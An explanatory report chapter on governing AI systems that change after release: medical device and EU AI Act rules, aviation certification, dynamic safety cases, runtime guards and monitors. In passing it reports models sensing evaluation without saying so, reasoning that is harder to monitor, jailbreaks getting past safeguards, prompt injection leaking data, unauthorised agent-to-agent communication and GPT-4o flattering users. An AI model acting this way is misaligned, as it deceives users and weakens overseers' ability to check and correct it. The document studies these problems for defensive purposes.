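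User feedback works well for failures that users notice and dislike, such as the broken commands and missing edits that are obvious to a programmer. But many of GPT-4o's users liked being flattered, and someone who gets help with malware has no reason to complain. Feedback will tend to reinforce harms that please the user, so a developer needs another source of information about them.

A company can also choose which parts of a system may learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating the stable components that hold the safety behaviour from those that adapt. Nobody yet knows how to do this completely inside a single neural network, and SafeAnchor's slow decline shows how difficult it is. But it is already possible when the safety component sits outside the network. For example, the email assistant could learn each employee's writing style without any change to its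 reference monitor.

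## How regulators treat products that change after approval

Regulators have a say in which parts of an approved medical device or aircraft may learn, and they must also decide when a changed product needs a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker make changes that the agency reviewed in advance without seeking a new approval. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception, which explicitly covers systems that keep learning in use. Aviation authorities still approve only models that do not change in service.

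### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

A US maker that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. That works for a pump whose design changes every few years, but it is slow for an AI model that the maker could improve every month. The FDA proposed a different approach in 2019, issued final guidance in December 2024, and updated it in August 2025.

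The approach relies on a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them;
- an assessment of how they will affect the device.

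If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application. Makers can use plans on all three main routes to the US market, including the strictest, which is for the riskiest devices.

The plan covers only the changes it describes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some modifications still require a new submission. For example, a maker cannot use a plan to give the device a new intended use, and generally needs the FDA's agreement to rewrite the plan itself. Any other change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules.

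Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, has an authorised plan for updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers used the plan to update Fibresolve. They retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears). The developers also had to check that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

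Fibresolve does not learn while doctors use it. Its plan lets the developers replace one locked model with another. In principle, a plan can also include updates the software makes automatically, but *AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. Even changes within an agreed plan go through controlled testing first. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, but that total includes devices with no plan.

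### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that diagnose patients or rank job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

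Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If another company makes such a change, Article 25 gives that company the provider's legal duties.

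Under the Act, if a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* makes clear that this includes systems that adapt automatically. In this respect, the Act is more open to learning in use than current US practice for medical devices.

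It is much less clear how precisely the provider has to describe the changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify the level of detail, and that EU medical device law has no direct equivalent to the concept of substantial modification. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) from the law firm White & Case lists substantial modification among several core concepts that leave businesses uncertain.

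The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, examines some difficult cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In two of them, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants. In one, it retrains the model regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In the other, it changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor provides. Both can change who gets an interview, even though neither involves new code.

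CERRE suggests that the EU publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as regulators have done for medical software. It also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. Describing a wide range of future changes avoids repeated assessments, but the provider must then show at the start that the system will comply throughout that range. If regulators accepted a broad description on weak evidence, the exception would cover almost any update.

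Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Providers must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

Retraining a diagnostic model on hospital records can reinforce its errors. Suppose a model flags 80 of the 100 patients in a hospital who have a disease. Doctors order a confirming test only for flagged patients, so the hospital records the other 20 as healthy. A model retrained on these records learns to classify similar patients as healthy and may miss more of them. If the developers also use the records to measure the old model's sensitivity, they will get 100% instead of the true 80%, because the records include only the cases it found. The hospital could detect the problem by giving the confirming test to a random sample of patients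 the model cleared.

These high-risk rules do not yet apply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the timetable, and the resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, including medical devices.

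The amendment also clarified a grace period, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but also gives them a reason to avoid improving an old system if the change might bring it under the new rules.

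### A diagnostic model retrained every month

Suppose a company sells a model that detects a lung disease in CT scans, and plans to retrain it every month on new scans from the hospitals that use it. Its FDA plan and its EU conformity assessment both describe this retraining, name the types of scanner and set the tests each version must pass. The table shows how the two regimes would treat five events, assuming the EU's 2028 rules already apply.

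| Event | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **February:** a retrained version passes every test | The company can release it without a new application | The change is not a substantial modification |
| **April:** a retrained version fails a test | The plan does not allow its release, so the old version stays in use | The version falls outside the agreed limits, and releasing it could require a new assessment |
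| **June:** the company wants to add scans from a new type of scanner | The ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new application | A new assessment is necessary if the change affects compliance |
| **September:** the company wants the model to detect lung cancer too | The new use requires a new application | The new purpose requires a new assessment |
| **November:** the company wants each hospital's copy to learn from its doctors' corrections | The plan would have to authorise automatic updates that differ between hospitals | The learning exception could apply if the first assessment had covered this, and the company must control feedback loops |

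The February retraining is easy to approve in principle, but the company may struggle to find enough patients for the test. Suppose each version must show, with 95% confidence, a sensitivity above 80%. If a version identifies 180 of 200 ill patients, or 90%, the company can be 95% confident that its true sensitivity is at least about 86%. If the company has only 20 newly confirmed patients in a month and the model identifies 18, the rate is still 90%, but the company can only be 95% confident that the true sensitivity is at least about 72%, so the version fails even though it may be just as good.

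The company could wait ten months to collect data on 200 patients, which defeats the purpose of monthly retraining. It could also test every version on the same 200 patients. But if it keeps adjusting the model after seeing those results, later versions may do well on these patients without doing equally well on others.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a substandard model will pass. A test at 95% confidence can have about a 5% chance of passing a model that falls just short of the standard. If a company submitted a different model of this kind every month, and each test used new patients, the chance that at least one would pass within a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A plan for frequent updates therefore needs stricter tests than a plan for one update.

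It also matters which earlier version each update is compared with. If the plan allowed sensitivity for any group of patients to be up to two percentage points lower than in the previous version, twelve successive versions could reduce one group's sensitivity from 90% to 66% within a year. If that group made up a tenth of all ill patients and nothing changed for the others, overall sensitivity would fall only from 90% to 87.6%, which would still pass the main test. Comparing every version with the original as well as the previous one would prevent this. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent it for overall performance, but its plan compared results for groups of patients with those of the previous version.

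Both regimes let the company keep retraining, and both can stop it from releasing a version that does badly on the agreed tests. This gives the regulator much more control than a single test before release would. But the regulator now relies on the design of the tests as much as on the product it first approved.

### Why models in aircraft stay frozen

Aviation authorities have so far avoided the problem of approving a range of future models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in March 2024, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a plan for AI the same year. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the two documents. All three work for companies that make helicopters or aircraft equipment.

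EASA separates training, which takes place on the ground, from use in the aircraft. The model used in flight must be a fixed version under change control. If the developer changes the hardware or software the model runs on, an impact analysis must establish which evidence is still valid. The FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It will approve only learned AI at first.

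EASA and the FAA also limit what the models may do. EASA initially accepts no models in software at levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It accepts models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is also level D, and pilots can ignore its suggestions.

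This caution has a technical basis. Engineers testing ordinary aviation software measure how much of the code their tests exercise, to help find untested parts. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this measure is useless for a neural network, because every input exercises all of its artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%. Regulators that do not yet have a good replacement have little reason to accept a model that also changes in flight.

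Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. The draft presented in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) excludes learning in operation and allows only models trained offline on labelled examples, at assurance level C or below. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is "either correct and qualified" or not. A retrained model is therefore a new version, however small the difference.

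The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, as well as systems that operate with no human present. A developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, so the proposal does not necessarily cover learning in flight. As of December 2026, manufacturers can still get approval only for frozen models.

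A frozen model can still perform worse when its surroundings drift from the conditions it was trained on. For example, a model that recognises runways may do worse after airports install new lighting. EASA's 2024 guidance therefore asks developers to look for drift in recorded data. In September 2026, EASA (2026) advised other countries' regulators to ask how an applicant will detect falling performance, new cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. If monitoring finds a problem, engineers can retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. Meanwhile, aircraft can carry the outdated model for months. That is tolerable for altitude suggestions that a pilot can ignore, but it would be harder to accept in a system under attack.

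### Whether bounded change and monitoring are enough

Critics object that approval covers either one version of the product or a range of changes its maker anticipated. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that a learning algorithm could come to differ from the version the FDA reviewed. Regulators reply that they limit how far a product may change and require its maker to monitor it after sale. That is a good answer when the maker can define acceptable performance and measure it in use. The lung model meets both conditions if hospitals keep confirming enough diagnoses, including some for patients the model has cleared.

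Monitoring is weaker in practice. According to *AEGIS*, current rules provide no systematic response when an algorithm's performance drifts. The FDA's database of harmful incidents does not capture a gradual decline, because no one has to report a decline in itself. A doctor may notice one missed diagnosis without being able to tell that the model now misses 15% of cases instead of 10%.

Even a well-tested update to one AI system can cause problems in other systems that rely on it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses this estimate to help set the dose of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the alarm system's results to help manage beds and discharges.

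The vendor of the first system then retrains it on more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and its estimates for elderly people become more accurate. But the other systems are still calibrated to the old scores. If an elderly patient's rating falls from high to low risk, the alarm system will alert a nurse only when the patient's readings are worse than those that would have triggered an alert before. Patients may be less safe as a result, even though nobody has changed the alarm system and the update to the first system may not count as a substantial modification. CERRE leaves open which vendor should be responsible. In the terms of the strong claim, one company's permitted change to its system S has altered the operating conditions E of another company's system.

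The gap is larger for security because attackers adapt to get past a model. Legal reassessment, like the impact analysis of ordinary software, starts with a change to the product, so the discovery of a new way to manipulate a frozen model does not by itself require a new conformity assessment. The AI Act does require high-risk systems to resist attacks throughout their lives, and providers must monitor them and correct failures. Protection against new attacks therefore depends on how quickly the provider detects and fixes a problem, rather than on the original approval.

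Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals more directly with threats when a product does change. CERRE reports that, under draft Commission guidance on this law, the questions are whether a software update opens new routes for attackers, makes new attacks possible or alters the likelihood or impact of known risks. These questions would cover the email assistant's new link to the invoicing system, but not attackers simply getting better at writing malicious emails.

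General-purpose models are even harder to fit into these regimes because they usually lack a stated purpose and an initial assessment, which the maker of a diagnostic model can use to judge each new version. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a chatbot for all its staff, some of whom start using it to compare job candidates. The software has not changed, but its use has moved close to an area that the Act treats as high-risk. It is unclear whether this gives the company a provider's duties.

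### Outside audits for US developers

In the United States, the closest equivalent for the largest AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) gives the first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

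These deadlines do not establish whether the auditors must return when a company retrains a model, gives it new tools or releases a new one. A commitment to hire an auditor by a certain date also differs from the FDA's arrangement, in which each new version must pass agreed tests before release. These companies change their products often, and at the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, an audit of one version could be out of date within months.

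## Keeping the safety argument current

If a company changes its product faster than auditors can reassess it, the company can keep revising its assurance case after release as evidence arrives. Engineers call this a dynamic safety case. The company still has to argue before release that the product is safe. It also lists the findings that would undermine that argument, decides in advance how to respond to them, and checks for them while people use the product.

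### From a document to a loop

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the idea in 2015, proposing that engineers identify the sources of uncertainty in a safety case, monitor them in operation, update their confidence and respond. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains how Denney and Pai quantified this process in 2024. They use counts of events in operation to revise the probabilities that engineers estimated during design, then re-estimate the overall risk from the revised probabilities.

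A survey cited by Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* found that keeping a safety case up to date is largely manual, costly and prone to error. They propose automating parts of the work. In their design for a robot that inspects a nuclear store, a claim can have a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95. If operating data push the score below the minimum, software reopens the claim. Engineers then choose whether to restore the evidence by proof, simulation or manual review, depending on the cost and the danger. So far the team has built only the part that works before release, which rewrites sections of the argument when the results of a formal check change.

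The full loop has five parts: a claim, an assumption behind it, a measured indicator, a trigger and a response. For the email assistant, it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Claim | Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attachment leaves without approval | All outgoing files pass the reference monitor | Files in the network log with no matching approval | One file | Block outgoing files until engineers find the route |
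| Injections rarely succeed | Attackers are no better than the testers | Hours testers need to find a working injection | Fewer than 40 hours | Allow drafts only, then repair and retest |
| January's results still apply | The vendor has not changed the model | Version number, and answers to a fixed set of prompts | Any unexplained change | Repeat the tests |

The last row deals with changes to a model supplied by another company. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on such models, which may change without notice. The application's owner cannot keep the system as it was when tested, but it can at least look for signs of a change.

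Developers who release new versions every week need to automate much of this. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each test result with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact file the developer tested. A retrained model has a different hash, so nobody can attach the old result to it by mistake. Software combines the results for all the parts and blocks the release if any score falls short.

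This is useful bookkeeping, but the rules for combining scores need their own evidence. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. If the scores are the share of attacks each model handles correctly, and a disagreement counts as a failure, the pair could score as low as 0.4 when the models fail on entirely different attacks. An automatic gate would then approve a release based on a figure that is too high.

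### How operating evidence changes confidence

Herd and Heinemann show how a score can rise and fall in use, using the example of a car's system for detecting traffic cones in highway construction zones. They attach a safety performance indicator to the claim that the detector works well enough. Such indicators come from a US standard for autonomous vehicles and compare a measurement with a threshold.

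Their method uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, the three parts are:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The tests don't justify so low an uncertainty, because the test images may not represent real roads, so Herd and Heinemann add some uncertainty by hand.

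In use, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. The method adds the new counts to the old ones, then penalizes any violations by moving part of the remaining belief to disbelief.

Suppose the engineers count their tests as only 40 observations, 38 good and two bad. The table shows the effect of the next ten frames, using a simple version of the penalty in which three violations in ten frames move 3/12, or a quarter, of the belief.

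| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten frames | 0.905 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| After ten good frames | 0.923 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| After three violations, without the penalty | 0.865 | 0.096 | 0.038 |
| After three violations, with the penalty | 0.649 | 0.313 | 0.038 |

It would take 140 good frames to bring belief back to its starting level, compared with 30 without the penalty. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from ordinary probability so that a violation has an immediate effect. The 0.649 is therefore better understood as an alarm level than as a 65% chance that the claim is true.

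The example also shows that the method depends heavily on the choice of indicator. The monitor counts a frame with no cones as a good one, so a stretch of empty road could restore confidence in a faulty detector. The experiment took place in a simulator that records where every cone is. A car on a real road has no such record, so engineers would need another sensor or people reviewing the video to count the cones the detector missed. The method also treats each group of ten frames as independent, although the same badly placed cone may appear in many groups.

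### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Because the developer cannot argue that the assistant lacks this ability, it argues that getting past the safeguards takes too much time. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work.

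The assistant refuses harmful requests, and classifiers screen both requests and answers. The developer verifies customers' identities, bans repeat offenders and pays for reports of jailbreaks. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

The developer measures the safeguards in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
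2. Testers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how long they take. It grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the answer from a version without safeguards.
3. A separate team finds out how long it takes to return after a ban. The developer adds this time whenever it would have banned one of the first team's accounts.
4. A mathematical model converts the total time into an estimate of risk.

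Let *p*_none(*t*), *p*_pre(*t*) and *p*_post(*t*) be a novice's chance of success after *t* days with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. If the work that takes *t* days with an unprotected assistant requires another *E*(*t*) days of defeating safeguards, then

*p*_post(*t* + *E*(*t*)) = *p*_pre(*t*).

The extra risk from releasing the assistant is

number of attempts per year × damage per success × (average *p*_post − average *p*_none).

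The averages cover the different lengths of time novices are willing to spend. The developer releases the assistant only if the extra risk is below a limit it set in advance.

Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and spend an average of 90 days on each. Every ten days of work adds half a percentage point to the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and a tenth as much with no assistant. The testers find that each day of useful help requires two more days of defeating safeguards, so 90 days of effort achieve only what 30 would have achieved without safeguards.

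| Situation | Extra days per useful day | Successes per year | Increase from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.09 | – |
| Safeguards as tested | 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Testers find a faster jailbreak | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Safeguards fail completely | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

If the limit is 0.25 extra successes a year, the developer can release the assistant but has to act before the effort needed to defeat the safeguards falls to about 1.65 days per useful day. That effort could fall if someone posts a jailbreak online or sells one cheaply, or if it becomes easier to open a new account after a ban. Testing therefore continues after release, and the testers may search the internet and black markets as a novice would.

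When the estimate approaches the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appeared and worked on every request. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still had to do the rest of the work. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, so the three-month figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

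The method suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. Prompt injection against the email assistant is one such threat, because one message may be enough to leak a contract.

The estimate also depends on the testers being at least as capable as the novices and trying hard. A weak or bored team would take longer to defeat the safeguards, which would lower the model's risk estimate. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying testers for each success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer.

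### A simple guard that takes over

Some failures need a response within seconds. Runtime assurance builds that response into the system, as the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals do with monitors and backup systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design called Simplex, in which a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over from the complex learned one if the system might leave its safe limits. In shielding, the monitor can block or change a single action and leave the learned controller in charge.

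In Abeywickrama and colleagues' example, a small safety controller slows a robot down when radiation rises above a set level. Above a second, higher level, it stops the robot to wait for retrieval. The controller ignores the operator's commands in both cases so that nobody can override it by mistake.

The monitor has to act in time, as on the warehouse's oily floor. Suppose a robot needs 12% of its battery to leave a building, uses up to 1% a minute, and has a monitor that checks the charge every two minutes. The monitor must send the robot out at 14%, because the charge could fall to 12% before the next check. If the battery ages and the same trip takes 18%, the old trigger will leave the robot stranded, even though the software works exactly as its engineers verified. The safety case therefore needs to include the battery's condition as an indicator.

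Zheng and colleagues also warn that engineers cannot turn every safety property into a monitor. Some properties depend on future behaviour or on physical conditions that no sensor measures, and others take too long to calculate. Where a monitor and a simple controller work, engineers can replace the learned controller without verifying the whole system again, provided the new one meets the same requirements where it connects to the other parts. For the email assistant, the reference monitor acts as the shield, and the fallback is to save drafts and send nothing.

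### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes triggers for re-evaluating systems that learn in use. A system would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and a larger change would automatically start a new evaluation. Developers would keep detailed logs of what the system had learned, so that investigators could trace a harmful change to its source. Evaluators would state how long they expect their results to remain valid. The Initiative says that none of its proposals is fully developed.

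Its proposal to separate stable parts from learning parts would make the other checks easier. A hash can confirm that a stable part is identical to the one evaluators tested. For the learning part, developers need to measure how much it has changed since testing. The change in its weights is a poor measure, as the earlier drift arithmetic showed. Measuring behaviour is more informative, but the results vary by chance.

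Suppose a developer tests every update with a new random sample of 2,000 harmful requests, and the approved version refuses 99% of such requests. On average, it will answer 20 per sample. If the developer starts a full evaluation whenever a version answers 30 or more, a model that has not become worse will trigger one in about 2% of checks. With an update every five hours, that is nearly 40 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 40 would reduce that to about one every ten years, but a model that had become 50% more likely to answer harmful requests would then pass about 95% of individual checks.

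### Watching a model's internals

Behavioural tests may also miss damage that has not yet affected the model's answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares these tests to a driving test for a car that modifies itself afterwards. It suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms that make a model refuse requests. For example, if researchers had identified 50 features responsible for refusals, they could check them after every update. Nobody yet has mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns.

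Researchers have made more progress with fixed models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One language model turns a set of internal numbers into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods.

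They used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This finding is relevant to the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who assumed that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because they judged that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A model that detects a test will not necessarily behave differently in it. But if developers want to rely on a judgement about 2025 models for later ones, they need a separate indicator of whether it still holds.

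Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes make it more urgent to inspect models' internal activity directly.

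Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey said that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. For now, a warning from an internal monitor can be a reason to re-examine a safety claim, but these monitors provide only weak evidence that the claim is true.

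### Safety by induction over updates

*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes defences that keep learning along with the system. The paper, which comes mainly from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls this safe-by-coevolution and compares it to an immune system that develops through exposure to disease. A fast safety model filters inputs and outputs, and a slower one reasons about difficult cases. A simulated attacker and a verifier, together called the "safety wind tunnel", constantly test both models. New attacks from real use help train the simulated attacker.

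Sun and colleagues argue by mathematical induction that such a system can stay safe indefinitely. Induction proves that something is true at every step by showing that it is true at the start and that each step preserves it. Let A_t be the system at step *t*, and let M be the set of systems that meet the safety conditions.

1. At some starting point, the system is safe: A_t₀ ∈ M.
2. Every update to a safe system produces another safe system: if A_t ∈ M, then A_t₊₁ ∈ M.
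3. The system is therefore safe at every step from the starting point onwards.

The conclusion follows from the first two lines, but Sun and colleagues present those lines as hypotheses and do not prove them. Critics doubt the second. To establish it, developers would have to verify each new version or prove that their update method can never produce an unsafe one, and nobody can currently do either for a large language model. The verifier in the wind tunnel does not solve this problem. Sun and colleagues allow it to be a set of rules, a classifier trained on known failures or a formal checker, and the first two can miss a new kind of failure.

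They rely partly on Guaranteed Safe AI for the starting point, although they criticise it for struggling in open-ended environments. Their induction also keeps M fixed. If M includes resistance to attackers, a new attack can put an unchanged system outside M between updates.

Sun and colleagues expect some threats to exceed the system's defences. For these cases they propose "reset and recover", where developers halt the system, redefine M and rebuild a safe version from trusted earlier parts. This is a sensible precaution, but it means starting a new induction because the previous one has failed.

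It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a system will be safe most of the time. Suppose one update in 1,000 makes the system unsafe without the verifier detecting it. The chance of getting through 1,000 updates without such a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if developers find and reverse each bad update after ten more updates, on average, the system is unsafe only about 1% of the time. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude or inaccurate answers, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic. Sun and colleagues accept that advanced AI must not make irreversible errors of that kind.

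### What the loop can miss

Every indicator reflects what somebody thought to measure, so a new threat may leave all of them unchanged. For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of monitor at Anthropic, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after it answers. Since June 2026, the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

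In tests on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the others. These figures treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so they do not count misuse that both monitors miss. If one conversation in 10,000 were high-priority, then in a million conversations self-assessment would correctly flag 94 of the 100 high-priority ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Claude therefore gives each flagged conversation a priority score to help human reviewers decide where to start.

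Monitors must handle the same changing inputs as the systems they watch. In self-assessment, the same model reads the same conversation, so a jailbreak that misleads Claude when it answers might also mislead it when it assesses the answer. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do. But each new model is then also a new monitor, so developers have to test it in both roles. A safety case is stronger if some of its indicators, such as a log of the files that left the company, do not depend on interpreting text.

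Constant testing is expensive, although automation is reducing the cost. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set the goal of an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, after comparing it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. A developer could run such a system after every update and save its human experts for versions that do unusually badly. Attackers can automate their searches too, so the developer still has to find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers can find them.

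The loop also depends on people acting when a trigger goes off. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, staff saw unauthorised communication between agents weeks before the company recognised its importance. Restricting a popular product costs money, and a company that sets its own triggers can relax them. Lee and colleagues propose that independent bodies check AI safety cases and store every approved version in a registry. Outsiders could then see whether a company had changed its triggers, much as the FDA can hold a device maker to an agreed change control plan.
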